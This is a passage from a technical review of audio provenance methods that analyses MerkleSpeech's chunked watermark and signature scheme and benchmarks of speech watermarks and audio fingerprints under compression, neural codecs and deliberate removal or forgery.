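The integrity result shows that the software could reproduce its own fingerprints exactly on a single Apple computer. Ono's experiment did not compare machines, and a listener may have a different processor or version of the audio library. Small differences in rounding could flip a bit that lies close to the border between 0 and 1, and a single flipped bit fails the chunk. Ono's checklist asks implementers to document the exact fingerprinting method and settings.

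To measure false matches, Ono cut three million two-second windows from the unenrolled recordings. Ono used half of them to set thresholds for a separate screening score and ran the other 1.5 million through the full check. None of those 1.5 million passed either tier.

The screening score could save work by picking out chunks worth decoding, but it is weak, and neither tier depends on it. A marked chunk outscored an unmarked window only about three times in four.

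Zero false matches in 1.5 million trials would very likely put the true rate below two in a million if the trials were independent, but the windows are far from independent. They come from about 2,420 recordings, an average of more than 600 from each, and the whole dataset could be divided into only about 9,700 non-overlapping chunks. Ono acknowledges that this makes the confidence intervals approximate. Treating each recording as one trial raises the upper limit on the false-match rate to 0.12%, or 0.15% with a two-sided interval. This is cautious, since two windows from one recording can contain quite different sounds, but it shows how much the two-in-a-million figure depends on assuming independence.

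### Why accidental matches should be rare

The design is a better reason than the experiment to expect few accidental matches. An unmarked window can match only if it passes the error-correcting decoder and the decoded payload contains an identifier that exists in the repository.

McEliece and Swanson (1985), in *On the Decoder Error Probability for Reed-Solomon Codes*, give a formula for how often completely random data gets past such a decoder. For a code of $n$ symbols, of which $r$ are check symbols, that corrects up to $t$ errors, the chance is approximately

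$$Q \approx q^{-r}\sum_{s=0}^{t}\binom{n}{s}(q-1)^s,$$

where $q$ is the number of values that a symbol can take. The sum counts all the strings within $t$ errors of a given valid codeword. In MerkleSpeech the symbols are bytes, so $q = 256$, with $n = 40$, $r = 8$ and $t = 4$. The result is about 2.1 in 100,000. Among 1.5 million windows of random data, roughly 31 would decode to some payload.

The decoder alone would therefore be a poor filter for a platform that checks millions of chunks a day. A longer code can do much better. The Voyager spacecraft used one with 32 check bytes. When there are more errors than that code can repair, McEliece and Swanson put the chance of an undetected wrong decoding below 3 in 100 trillion. But MerkleSpeech cannot fit that many check bytes into two seconds of speech.

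The repository lookup does most of the filtering. If only 64 bits of the identifier were random and the repository held a million manifests, a random identifier would match one of them about five times in 100 trillion. Together with the decoder's filter, the lookup makes accidental matches negligible even for a large service.

These figures are estimates because real speech doesn't produce perfectly random bytes. They also cover only accidental matches. If someone copies a genuine payload into another recording, that recording will pass the lookup every time.

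### Results after processing

Ono then applied eight kinds of processing to 90 marked chunks, three from each of 30 recordings. The attribution and integrity columns give the share of chunks that passed each tier.

| Processing | Attribution | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Mild clipping, which flattens peaks above 95% of full scale | 100% | 100% |
| Resampling to 12 kHz and back | 100% | 0% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz and back | 100% | 0% |
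| Noise at 30 dB (one thousandth of the speech power) | 100% | 0% |
| Bandpass filter, keeping 300–3,400 Hz | 86% | 0% |
| Noise at 20 dB (one hundredth) | 61% | 0% |
| Noise at 10 dB (one tenth) | 0% | 0% |
| Reverberation lasting 0.3 seconds | 0% | 0% |

With 90 chunks per condition, the percentages are fairly rough. The 95% interval for the 61% result runs from about 51% to 71%, even assuming that chunks from the same recording are independent.

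Every chunk in the attribution tier was still readable after resampling to 8 kHz, which removes about as much of the spectrum as an old telephone line does. But reverberation of 0.3 seconds, typical of a furnished room, destroyed every watermark. If someone played the announcement through a loudspeaker and recorded it on a phone across the room, the prototype would probably find nothing.

Attributing a whole recording is easier than the table suggests, because one readable chunk is enough to find the issuer. An eight-second radio excerpt usually contains three complete chunks. If each chunk independently had a 61% chance of being readable, at least one would be readable 94% of the time. Noise tends to affect neighbouring chunks together, so the true figure is probably lower.

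Of the eight conditions, the integrity tier accepted only mild clipping, which Ono describes as nearly the same as leaving the audio alone. Speech rarely reaches 95% of full scale, so clipping at that level probably left most chunks unchanged. In the other seven conditions, it gave the same results as a check that rejects everything.

Ono presents this strictness as intentional. But the pass rates don't show how much the fingerprints differed from the originals. If bits flip independently, a flip rate of just 2% is more likely than not to make all 90 chunks fail. So the fingerprints of resampled speech could be very close to the originals, and a test that allowed small differences might accept them.

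### The cost in sound quality

At its default strength, the watermark has a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.1 dB, so the change it makes to the recording has about one thirty-second the power of the speech. Ono varied the strength and tested each version with 20 dB noise.

| Setting | Signal-to-noise ratio | Watermark power relative to the speech | Chunks passing attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | about 27 dB | 1/500 | 0% |
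| Default | 15.1 dB | 1/32 | 52% |
| Strongest | 9.1 dB | 1/8 | 94% |

The default scored 52% here and 61% in the main test on the same 90 chunks. Ono had enrolled the chunks again with a new identifier, which changed the embedded bits. The difference between the scores is within the statistical uncertainty.

Ratios of 15.1 dB and 9.1 dB are low for a watermark that listeners are not supposed to notice, though Ono calls the weakest setting nearly imperceptible. At the default setting, the watermark is about three times as powerful as the noise in the 20 dB test. A watermark that follows the shape of the speech can be less audible than noise of equal power, so only a listening test could show whether people would hear it. Ono measured quality only by the ratio. A broadcaster would want to know whether listeners would notice the watermark before applying it to a professional recording.

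### Fingerprinting before or after marking

Ono's pseudocode computes the fingerprints before adding the watermark, but the prototype computes them afterwards. The order matters because listeners receive only the marked version. Noise at 30 dB, about thirty times weaker than the default watermark, changed the fingerprint of every chunk. If the company followed the pseudocode, its untouched announcement would almost certainly fail the integrity check.

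The prototype's order avoids this problem but creates another if the payload includes part of the root. The root depends on the fingerprints, the fingerprints depend on the marked audio, and the marked audio depends on the payload, so the software would need part of the root before it could calculate the root.

In theory, the software could guess the part of the root that goes in the payload, mark the recording, compute the root, and repeat until the guess matched. For a 32-bit piece of the root, this would take about four billion attempts on average. The practical solution is to leave the root out of the payload. The identifier doesn't have this problem, because the software picks it at random before changing the audio.

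Leaving the root out of the watermark has a small drawback. The watermark then contains only the identifier and the index, so an issuer who signed two trees under the same identifier could later present either one as the original record. Including part of the root would help tie the recording to one tree.

### When attribution passes and integrity fails

Ono takes this combination to mean that the issuer watermarked the chunk and the audio has changed since enrolment. This is correct provided nobody else can add the watermark and the verifier's software reproduces fingerprints exactly. Resampling does change the audio.

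The difficulty is that a listener usually wants to know about a different sort of change. Suppose a platform resamples every file it receives, and someone has also replaced "Friday" with "Tuesday" in one copy. The failed integrity check should alter the listener's estimate of the odds that the chunk has a changed word by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{integrity fails} \mid \text{resampled and edited})}{P(\text{integrity fails} \mid \text{resampled only})}.$$

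The numerator is practically 1. Since none of the 90 resampled chunks passed, the denominator is very likely above 0.97, so the factor is at most about 1.03. A listener who thought there was a one in a thousand chance of tampering should think the chance is about the same after the check fails.

On the company's own website, the same failure would point to tampering or a technical fault, because nothing should alter the file there. Ono suggests a similar division, with the attribution tier as a first check and the integrity tier for cases that need strict proof, which could include archives or evidence in court.

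Ono also proposes replacing the MFCC fingerprint with one from a speech model trained on unlabelled recordings, hoping it would stay stable under harmless processing. Ono notes that this tolerance would weaken the integrity guarantee. The choice of fingerprint matters even in the strict version, because two different sounds can share a perceptual fingerprint. The tree and signature prove that a fingerprint was in the original record, so the protection against altered speech can be no better than the fingerprint.

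### Deleted and reordered chunks

The integrity tier can also pass every chunk of a rearranged recording. Suppose chunks 6 to 9 of the water company's announcement each contain one phrase, and an editor cuts the original file exactly at the chunk boundaries without re-encoding it.

| Version | Chunk indices | What listeners hear |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6, 7, 8, 9 | "The tap water is unsafe in the northern district. The tap water is safe in the southern district." |
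| Two chunks deleted | 6, 9 | "The tap water is unsafe in the southern district." |
| Two chunks exchanged | 6, 9, 8, 7 | "The tap water is unsafe in the southern district. The tap water is safe in the northern district." |

In both altered versions, every remaining chunk has its original watermark and fingerprint, and its inclusion proof still leads to the signed root, so it passes both tiers. An app that counted the chunks that passed would report 100% integrity for a message that sends people in the northern district to the wrong tap.

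Only the sequence of indices reveals the edit. In an unedited stretch, each index is one higher than the last. A verifier can easily test for this, but the test is an extra step, because an inclusion proof covers one chunk and does not show which chunks the listener heard before or after it.

This behaviour follows from why engineers adopted such trees. Wong and Lam wanted receivers to verify each packet on its own, because networks lose packets and different receivers may need different parts of a stream. They rejected an earlier technique in which each packet carried a hash of the next one and the sender signed the first. With that technique, a receiver needs every packet from the beginning, so a deleted chunk would stop verification at the gap. The radio station's eight-second excerpt would also fail, even if the station had quoted the company faithfully.

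An index check therefore shouldn't treat every gap as tampering. It could report that a clip contains chunks 3 to 5, or jumps from chunk 6 to chunk 9, and let listeners consider why.

A missing ending is harder to spot. Suppose the announcement came from an emergency drill and its last two chunks said, "This is only a test." If someone removes them, the remaining indices run from 0 to 12 without a gap. Ono's signature formula includes no chunk count, so a verifier can't tell directly from the signature that two chunks are missing. The IETF's certificate logs avoid this problem by signing the number of entries together with the root, and MerkleSpeech could do the same. A verifier could also request a proof for chunk 13 from the repository, and a valid one would show that the recording once continued past chunk 12.

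### Cuts inside a chunk

Ono tested three kinds of splices: inserted segments, removed or muted segments, and recordings that mixed chunks from two enrolled sources. Both tiers scored perfectly. Every edit replaced, added or removed whole chunks at their exact boundaries, and each chunk carries its own identifier and index, so the software only had to read the labels. Ono says perfect scores follow from this design and treats the test mainly as a check that the labels pass through the system correctly.

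The task in the test of mixed recordings was to identify each chunk's source. The test would not reveal whether chunks from a single source were out of order, because they would all have the same source.

Real edits rarely line up with chunk boundaries. At 16,000 samples per second, a two-second chunk has 32,000 possible starting points, and only one matches the original division. Ono expects an edit inside a chunk to damage both the watermark and the fingerprint. The verifier could then locate the edit only to within about two seconds.

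Replacing "Friday" with a cloned "Tuesday" might therefore leave a chunk with no readable watermark, instead of one that passes attribution and fails integrity. In a resampled recording of fifteen chunks, one unreadable chunk would be a useful clue, because all 90 test chunks remained readable after resampling. With 20 dB noise it would not, because about six of the fifteen chunks would be unreadable anyway.

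Inserting audio also delays every later chunk. If someone adds half a second near the start, a verifier that divides the received file at fixed two-second intervals will cut across all the later chunks, so it has to search for the right alignment. Trimming the start of a file causes the same problem. Ono suggests overlapping chunks to locate edits more precisely, which would require more payloads and fingerprints, but did not test them.

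### Public signatures and a secret watermark key

Ono's description of MerkleSpeech as publicly verifiable is accurate from step 2 of the check onwards, where anyone can fetch the manifest, verify the signature and test the fingerprint. But the verifier must first read the watermark, which requires a key that determines how the payload bits are arranged in the sound.

If the company keeps this key secret, listeners have to send the audio to the company or to a service that holds the key, and trust the payload that comes back. Publishing the key would remove that dependence, but then anyone could write a valid identifier and index into unrelated speech, which would pass the attribution tier. The forged chunk would fail the integrity tier, but that would not expose it as a forgery, because every faithful copy that a platform has resampled also fails.

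A better watermark does not remove this choice. *KeyBound* (2026) presents a learned speech watermark that decodes no better than chance without its key. This protects the payload from outsiders, but the public then needs someone with the key to read it.

### Processing that the experiment left out

None of the eight conditions changed the volume. The prototype hides its bits in the logarithm of each frequency component's strength, and doubling a recording's amplitude adds the same amount to all of those logarithms. In the example with even and odd numbers, adding 1 to every value would flip every bit. Software can prevent this by adjusting the volume before decoding, but a test would have to show that the adjustment is accurate enough.

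The conditions also included no lossy codec, not even MP3 or AAC. Ono identifies neural codecs as the next thing to test, because earlier studies found them especially damaging to watermarks added after the speech is complete.

The results for *KeyBound* suggest why this could be a serious problem for MerkleSpeech. In tests on two systems absent from its training, the neural codec DAC and the speech-generating network BigVGAN, the detector could still find the watermark but recovered the exact payload less reliably. A service that only wants to label speech as synthetic might accept that, but MerkleSpeech needs the entire identifier and index, and it can repair only four wrong bytes in forty. If more are wrong, the verifier has nothing to look up and both tiers fail.

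## Benchmarks of watermarks and fingerprints under ordinary processing

Ono's experiment did not test lossy compression, the most common processing that shared audio undergoes. Other researchers have tested existing tools against lossy codecs, and Kazempourradi and colleagues published the broadest of these benchmarks in October 2026. They tested watermarks and fingerprints separately, then tested both on the same processed copies. All three work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops provenance software but makes none of the tools in the benchmark. They have published their scripts and the result of every query, so outsiders can check the figures.

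The benchmark measures whether a tool can still link a processed copy to the right recording, as attribution requires. None of its audio tests changes what is said in a recording, so it provides little evidence about integrity.

### How the watermarks work

AudioSeal, which San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, consists of two neural networks that learn together. The generator takes a recording $s$ and produces a quiet signal $\delta$ of the same length. The marked recording is their sum:

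$$s_w = s + \delta.$$

The detector estimates the probability that each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio carries the mark. During training, the researchers replaced random stretches of marked audio with the original, silence or another recording, so the detector had to find where the mark started and stopped. They also applied filters, noise, resampling and MP3 compression. To keep the mark inaudible, they penalised it most where it was loud relative to the speech in the same frequency band at the same moment, because a louder sound hides a quieter one close to it in time and frequency.

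Another 16 outputs estimate the message bits at every sample. The software averages each one over all the samples where it finds the mark, then picks the assigned identifier that differs from the result in the fewest bits.

WavMark hides 32 bits in each one-second block of audio. San Roman and colleagues describe ten of those bits as a fixed synchronisation pattern and the other 22 as the message. The decoder checks a one-second window for the pattern and moves forward a twentieth of a second if it isn't there. Once it finds the pattern, it can jump a full second to the next block. This makes WavMark slow on unmarked audio, where the decoder has to try every window. The version in the October benchmark carries 16 message bits.

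SilentCipher works on audio at 44,100 samples per second and uses a model of human hearing to limit the strength of its mark.

### Watermarks after MP3, AAC and resampling

Kazempourradi and colleagues watermarked 46 clips, 40 of them audiobook readings by different speakers and six of them music. They then applied ten kinds of processing: three bitrates each of MP3 and AAC, resampling to 22.05 kHz and to 8 kHz and back, lowering the volume, and adding faint noise. The table also gives PESQ, a computed estimate of speech quality (higher is better).

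| Watermark | Bits correct after MP3 at 128 kb/s | Whole payload correct after the same MP3 | Whole payload correct, average of all ten | PESQ of the marked speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal, base model | 99.7% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 4.44 |
| AudioSeal, streaming model at half strength | 99.6% | 98.6% | 84.2% | 4.55 |
| WavMark | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 4.15 |
| SilentCipher | 100% | 100% | 84.1% | 4.59 |

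The two AudioSeal models had similar results after MP3 compression but very different ones after resampling to 8 kHz and back. After resampling, the base model still had 99.9% of its bits right, while the streaming model had 50.5%, which is about chance. The base model puts most of its mark below about 2 kHz, and the streaming model puts most of its mark between about 4 and 6 kHz, a range that this resampling removes. A water company that chose the streaming model for its slightly better sound would lose the mark on telephone-quality copies, and could not have predicted this from an MP3 test.

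AudioSeal and WavMark did not need each compressed clip to be aligned with its original before decoding, because both tools search for their own watermark. When the researchers repeated the MP3 and AAC tests without alignment, the AudioSeal base model decoded 99.9% of its bits correctly and WavMark decoded 100%. They did not include SilentCipher in the repeat.

The benchmark's 46 clips are enough to show that these marks usually survive everyday codecs, but too few to compare tools that differ by a percentage point. Its six pieces of music provide almost no evidence about music in general. All the speech came from human readers, so the benchmark did not test the synthetic voices that many issuers would want to mark.

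In an earlier benchmark, *A Comprehensive Real-World Assessment of Audio Watermarking Algorithms*, Özer, Choi and colleagues (2025) reported different results for MP3. They put four watermarks through 20 kinds of distortion, using uncompressed speech, music and environmental sounds. After MP3 compression, they recovered WavMark's whole message only 29% to 34% of the time, and SilentCipher's 14% to 17%. The WavMark result looks like an outlier. In *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, WavMark's message survived 86.9% of the time at only 32 kb/s, a harsher setting than any that Özer and colleagues used. A difference in software or settings is a more likely cause than MP3 itself. SilentCipher's low score could come from codec delay, which the October benchmark removed before decoding.

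Özer and colleagues also found a weakness that the October benchmark did not test for. Flipping the sign of every sample in a waveform does not audibly change an ordinary recording. After this change, AudioSeal recovered only 18% of its bits correctly, far fewer than guessing would give, and no complete messages. Retraining AudioSeal with this distortion included raised the share of complete messages to 72%.

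### How the fingerprints work

Chromaprint turns a recording into a sequence of short codes, each describing how the sound's energy is spread across frequency bands around one moment. A search starts by comparing the first 20 bits of each code with those of stored codes. Each match counts as a vote for one recording at one time offset. The software then aligns the two sequences at the offset with the most votes and measures what share of all their bits differ.

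audfprint creates each landmark by pairing two nearby peaks in the spectrum and hashing their frequencies and the time between them. Peaks are the loudest points in the spectrum, so many still stand out when someone talks or plays music over the recording.

The neural music fingerprint NMFP describes each second of audio with a list of numbers. Its developers trained the network to give a damaged segment nearly the same numbers as the original. To identify a query, the system finds the stored recording that each segment most resembles and picks the recording with the most matches.

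Chromaprint, audfprint and NMFP all store a description of the recording as it unfolds over time. In the benchmark, the average entry took about 0.9 kilobytes with Chromaprint, 5 with audfprint and 30 with NMFP. The ISCC Audio-Code, an open international standard, condenses the whole Chromaprint sequence into a single code of 64 or 256 bits. This code is convenient to store in a manifest, but it describes the entire file, so it led to the right recording only 10% of the time when given five seconds of a thirty-second track.

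### Fingerprints after twenty kinds of processing

For the fingerprint tests, Kazempourradi and colleagues built an index of 6,350 recordings, mostly music with some speech. They treated 1,000 of these as registered items and searched for copies after 20 kinds of processing. The processing included codecs, noise, other music playing over the recording, reverberation, short excerpts, a simulated re-recording, and changes of pitch and speed.

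A copy counted as detected only if the right recording ranked first and its score passed a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using tracks that were not in the index, aiming for a false match on 1% of those queries.

| | Chromaprint | audfprint | NMFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, all 20 kinds of processing | 70.4% | 66.0% | 86.2% |
| Right recording ranked first, ignoring the threshold | 80.5% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
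| Ranked first: five-second excerpt of a track | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Ranked first: other music at equal volume | 27% | 88% | 91% |
| Ranked first: simulated re-recording | 45% | 85% | 100% |
| Ranked first: pitch raised by two semitones | 0.6% | 7.1% | 5.7% |

Chromaprint's lead over audfprint in the top row may only reflect where the thresholds happened to fall. The 95% interval for audfprint runs from 53% to 74%, and it ranked the right recording first more often. The choice between them depends mainly on what happens to the audio. If the radio station talks or plays music over the water company's announcement, audfprint is the better choice.

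NMFP's higher score should be read with some caution because its developers trained it on the same music archive that supplied the test tracks, and the researchers could not tell which of those tracks were in its training data. The score also depends on the background music. When that music was as loud as the recording, NMFP found the recording about half as often in an earlier run that used different background tracks.

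Raising the pitch by two semitones multiplies every frequency by $2^{2/12}$, or about 1.12. A peak at 1,000 Hz moves to 1,122 Hz, so the hash built from it changes, and energy moves from one of Chromaprint's bands into the next. The listener hears the same words in a slightly higher voice. Speeding a recording up by a few percent has a similar effect, and all three tools also failed on it. Only CLAP, a network that describes the general sound of a recording, could usually match pitch-shifted copies, ranking the right item first 91% of the time. With noise at a tenth of the recording's power, that rate was 17%, and overall CLAP detected just 38.6% of copies.

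A fingerprint tolerant enough to find processed copies is a poor test of integrity. Kazempourradi and colleagues confirmed this for images, where one fingerprint still matched the original 99% of the time after an edit to 1% of the picture.

The search also estimates where a copy falls in the original, which could help with an integrity check. For excerpts and re-recordings, Chromaprint located this position to within half a second 98.9% of the time, with a typical error of 27 milliseconds. If the registry also kept the original audio, software could line up the two recordings and play the same sentence from each.

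### Both marks on the same copies

Kazempourradi and colleagues also added AudioSeal watermarks to 200 registered recordings and put the results through the same 20 kinds of processing. AudioSeal returned the correct key for 24% of the processed copies, and Chromaprint identified 67%. Both succeeded on 21%, and at least one succeeded on 71%.

Adding the watermark to Chromaprint gained about four percentage points, mainly on copies that had gone through a telephone-style filter or had loud music over them. With audfprint, which handles loud music better, the gain was about one point. No combination helped with changes of pitch, tempo or speed.

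AudioSeal recovered 98% of its payloads in the watermark tests but scored 24% under a harsher set of 20 conditions, mostly because the processing was different. Eight of the ten conditions in the watermark tests were codecs or resampling, and none of the ten changed the timing. Only three of the ten reappear in the harsher set, which also includes heavy noise, reverberation and changes of speed. The average counts each of the 20 conditions equally, so AudioSeal would score 24% if it survived about five of them and failed the rest. Neither figure predicts how often the mark would survive in real use, because nobody has weighted the conditions by how often listeners' copies go through them.

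The scoring rule also matters. A recovered key counted only if the detector found the mark in at least half of the audio and all 16 bits were right. If each bit is correct with probability $b$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are correct is $b^{16}$:

| Bits correct | Whole key correct |
|---|---|
| 99% | 85% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 90% | 19% |

San Roman and colleagues use a rule that picks the nearest assigned identifier. With 200 randomly chosen identifiers, the nearest other one usually differs in only two or three bits, so the rule could safely correct one wrong bit but seldom more.

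A watermark can survive changes in pitch and speed. In *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested five watermarks on 200 five-second speech clips, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on unmarked clips. They detected AudioSeal in 4% of pitch-shifted clips and 15% of clips with altered speed, and never detected WavMark in either. They detected MaskMark, which O'Reilly had helped to design, in every clip in both cases. They tested only whether a mark was present, not whether its message could be read.

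### False matches as the registry grows

A service has to compare each 16-bit reading with every key it has assigned. With $K$ keys in use, the chance that a random reading matches one of them is

$$\frac{K}{65{,}536},$$

which is 0.3% for 200 recordings and 46% for 30,000. Keys assigned at random also collide with each other long before they run out. Among 200 recordings, the chance that at least two share a key is about 26%. It happened in the benchmark, where two of the 200 recordings ended up with the same key. A registry can avoid collisions by handing out keys in order, but then it has none left after 65,536 recordings.

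The main safeguard is the detector, which has to find a mark before anyone reads the key. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran AudioSeal's detector on 8,400 copies of 400 unmarked tracks. It reported a mark once, and the key it read was not assigned to anyone. Neither AudioSeal nor WavMark raised a false alarm on the 46 unmarked clips in the watermark tests, but with so few clips the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7.7%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would have required 3,688 unmarked clips with no false alarms.

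For fingerprints, the expected number of false matches per query about an unregistered recording is $N \times p$, where $N$ is the number of items in the registry and $p$ is the average chance that an unrelated pair passes the threshold. The chance of at least one false match cannot exceed this number. In the benchmark, false matches in 1% of queries against an index of 6,350 recordings correspond to a $p$ of about 1.6 in a million. A service using the same threshold with ten million recordings could expect about 16 false matches per query about an unregistered recording.

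To keep the risk at 1% with ten million recordings, $p$ has to be one in a billion or lower. The strictest threshold that the audio data could support was one in a million. At that threshold, detection fell from 70.4% to 68.8% for Chromaprint, from 86.2% to 84.6% for NMFP, and from 66.0% to 59.9% for audfprint. The detection rates at one in a billion, a threshold a thousand times stricter, are unknown. The unregistered queries were also all music. The benchmark has no pair of public announcements that open with the same sentence in the same synthetic voice, and these might be easier to confuse than two songs.

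### Duplicate recordings

Some of the worst false matches in the benchmark came from duplicate recordings in the music archive. The archive held some recordings under two track numbers, and 17 of the 400 supposedly unregistered tracks were copies of tracks in the index. Every good fingerprint matched them perfectly. Because they made up about 4% of the unregistered tracks, a threshold that allowed only 1% of false matches had to reject most of these copies, and many genuine matches with them. Removing the 17 tracks and counting duplicates of registered tracks as the same item raised Chromaprint's detection rate from 36.4% to 70.4%.

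A provenance registry will face the same problem. Suppose the water company registers its announcement and a radio station registers its own broadcast of the same file. The fingerprint correctly identifies the sound, but it matches two entries from different issuers and cannot show which of them published the recording first. Kazempourradi and colleagues advise services to treat a match as a pointer to candidate manifests. With a watermark, the key still leads to the company if the station broadcast the company's marked file without adding its own mark.

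### Fingerprinting the published file

MerkleSpeech has to compute its fingerprints after adding the watermark, and this order can also matter for fingerprints that tolerate more change. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested images with the ISCC code and found that 62% of the marked images no longer matched their unmarked originals. When the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked versions, detection of processed copies fell from 47% to 19%. A sturdier image fingerprint failed to match in only 0.3% of cases.

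They report no such figures for audio. Adding AudioSeal's watermark would probably do little harm to Chromaprint or audfprint fingerprints, because the watermark is about 27 dB quieter than the recording and both fingerprints tolerate louder noise than that.

### Neural codecs

*AudioMarkBench* compared the watermarks AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre in 2024, but it included only two neural codecs, both early ones. Newer codecs compress speech into far fewer bits, and watermarks perform differently under them.

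A neural codec analyses the sound, replaces the result with the nearest entries in a learned codebook, and generates new audio from those entries. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) attributes the weakness of most watermarks to this process, which rebuilds the waveform or spectrum that carries them. Özer and colleagues expect neural codecs to defeat inaudible watermarks if both technologies keep improving.

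O'Reilly and colleagues measured how often a detector still found the watermark at a false alarm rate of 1% on unmarked clips. Juvela (2026) used the same measure in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*. On this measure, a score of about 1% means that the detector can't tell marked clips from unmarked ones. Juvela also trained a new watermark to withstand the recent codecs Mimi and SNAC by including them in training.

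| Codec | AudioSeal, O'Reilly and colleagues | AudioSeal, Juvela | WavMark, O'Reilly and colleagues | WavMark, Juvela | Juvela's new mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 100% | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| EnCodec, 6 kb/s in Juvela's test | 100% | 62.7% | 0% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 0% | 2.2% | 0% | 2.2% | 62.6% |
| Mimi | not tested | 1.3% | not tested | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| SNAC | not tested | 1.0% | not tested | 1.1% | 80.0% |
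| NanoCodec | not tested | 0.9% | not tested | 0.4% | 77.2% |

AudioSeal, whose networks borrow their design from EnCodec, survives that codec and DAC fairly well but does not survive SpeechTokenizer, Mimi, SNAC or NanoCodec at all. These four codecs do not obviously damage the audio. When O'Reilly and colleagues ran speech recognition on the SpeechTokenizer copies, the text differed in only about 1% of characters.

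The two studies disagree about whether WavMark survives DAC. Özer and colleagues also recovered nothing from WavMark after DAC. Juvela gave the decoder the start of each one-second block and averaged the bits over all the blocks, so the decoder did not have to find the synchronisation pattern. This may fully explain the disagreement. If so, some of WavMark's signal survives DAC, but a listener using the tool normally could not detect it.

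Juvela's new mark shows that training can help a watermark survive neural codecs, even ones not used in training, such as EnCodec and NanoCodec. In a listening test with 26 people, the marked speech sounded about as good as the originals. But the new mark was detected less often than AudioSeal after MP3 compression at 32 kb/s (87.2% of clips against 100%) and after reverberation (25.4% against 81.7%). After three neural codecs in a row, detection of the new mark fell to 21.9%.

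Detecting a mark is also easier than reading it. Özer and colleagues recovered AudioSeal's complete message after EnCodec in 65% to 78% of cases, and after DAC in none. Retraining AudioSeal with both codecs raised the EnCodec figure to between 79% and 90% but left the DAC figure at zero. DAC can be less destructive, depending on the level of detail at which it runs. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* tested three levels, and AudioSeal's complete message survived in 48.3% of cases at the coarsest and 89.9% at the finest. For the paper's own watermark, DeltaMark, detection stayed above 96% at all three levels, but the complete message survived in only 56.5% to 76.1% of cases. After another codec, TiCodec, neither tool recovered any messages.

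For provenance the message has to be readable, and several designs from 2026 put it into the codes that neural codecs use. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) writes it into SpeechTokenizer's codes and reports much better survival for both detection and message recovery. *MARC* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) embeds it while a model is generating the audio. It read 97.3% of the bits correctly from unmodified output and could still extract the mark after the audio passed through a range of codecs. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, a 16-bit message would be recovered intact only about 65% of the time, so the method would need error correction even for unmodified audio. *MARC* also can't mark a recording of a human speaker, since no model generated it.

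It is unclear whether fingerprints withstand neural codecs better. The 20 kinds of processing in the October benchmark did not include a neural codec.

### The payload gap

The watermarks that survive everyday codecs well carry 16 to 40 bits. MerkleSpeech needs 196 to 236 bits, before error correction, in every two-second chunk of speech, because each chunk must carry its own pointer and position. At the settings that Özer and colleagues used, AudioSeal and WavMark carried about 5.3 bits per second. At that rate, 196 bits would take 37 seconds, longer than the water company's whole announcement. WavMark can carry up to 32 bits per second, including its synchronisation pattern, but that would supply only 64 bits per chunk.

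Different design choices could close part of the gap. MerkleSpeech's long random identifier lets issuers work without a central registry and makes accidental matches rare. A single registry could instead assign short identifiers in order. If a two-second chunk could hold 40 bits, 11 would be enough to number the chunks in an hour of speech, and the other 29 would distinguish about 537 million recordings. But this would leave no room for error correction, and as the registry filled up, a garbled reading would be more likely to match a registered recording.

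The other way to close the gap is to hide more bits and accept lower sound quality. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) fits an entire digital signature into ten seconds of speech. The 1,160-bit payload contains a 49-byte message, its 64-byte signature, 2 bytes for the length and 30 check bytes. The software writes this payload twice, once in the phase of selected frequency components and once in their relative strength, and accepts the audio if either copy yields a valid signature.

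Of 1,000 clips, 98.3% passed verification when untouched and 97.5% after MP3 compression at 128 kb/s. The strength-based copy raised the MP3 rate from the 77% achieved with phase alone. The scheme carries 232 bits every two seconds, short of the 320 that MerkleSpeech uses including its check bytes.

The marked speech had an average PESQ of 3.02, compared with 4.44 for AudioSeal in the October benchmark. Yang and colleagues could not hear the mark in informal listening but ran no formal listening test. None of their eight test conditions added noise or used a neural codec. The cropping tests silenced only the end of each clip, so the decoder never had to search for the start of the payload.

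## Tests against forged, copied and contradictory marks

Unlike a codec, which damages a watermark by accident, someone who wants to deceive listeners can choose what to damage and can also add marks. *VoxWatermark* (2026), a benchmark of watermark detection, distinguishes removal, which lets synthetic audio pass unnoticed, from forgery, which puts a genuine-looking mark on audio that never had one and can frame an innocent person. A signer can also deceive listeners by signing a misleading manifest, without altering any mark.

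These deceptions undermine different claims. Stripping the watermark from the water company's announcement removes its attribution to the company. Copying the watermark onto other speech falsely attributes that speech to the company. If a signer conceals that a recording is synthetic, the hash and signature checks still pass, so the recording's integrity is intact, but the listener is misled.

### Removed watermarks and evaded fingerprints

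The detector for the speech watermark *KeyBound* found the mark in every test clip after thirteen kinds of fixed processing. The developers then tried a network trained to remove the mark without access to the detector or the secret key, and detection fell to 2%. The cleaned copies also had better sound quality than the marked ones, with an average PESQ of 4.42 against 3.03.

Operators often respond to watermark removal by keeping the detector secret, so that attackers cannot check whether an attempt has worked. Secrecy would not have stopped this remover, and it leaves listeners dependent on whoever runs the detector. *KeyBound* proposes a compromise in which anyone can test whether a mark is present, but only a key holder can read whose it is. The public test still lets attackers check whether they have removed the mark.

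An attacker can't strip a fingerprint from a recording but can alter the recording until it stops matching. In security tests on 60 registered tracks, Kazempourradi and colleagues made CLAP miss every track by adding a signal with about a ten-thousandth of the music's power. Chromaprint still matched all 60. However, a slight change of pitch or tempo was usually enough to defeat Chromaprint and audfprint, whereas CLAP failed only after an audible change. A service could run two different kinds of fingerprint, but this would require a second index and add a second source of false matches.

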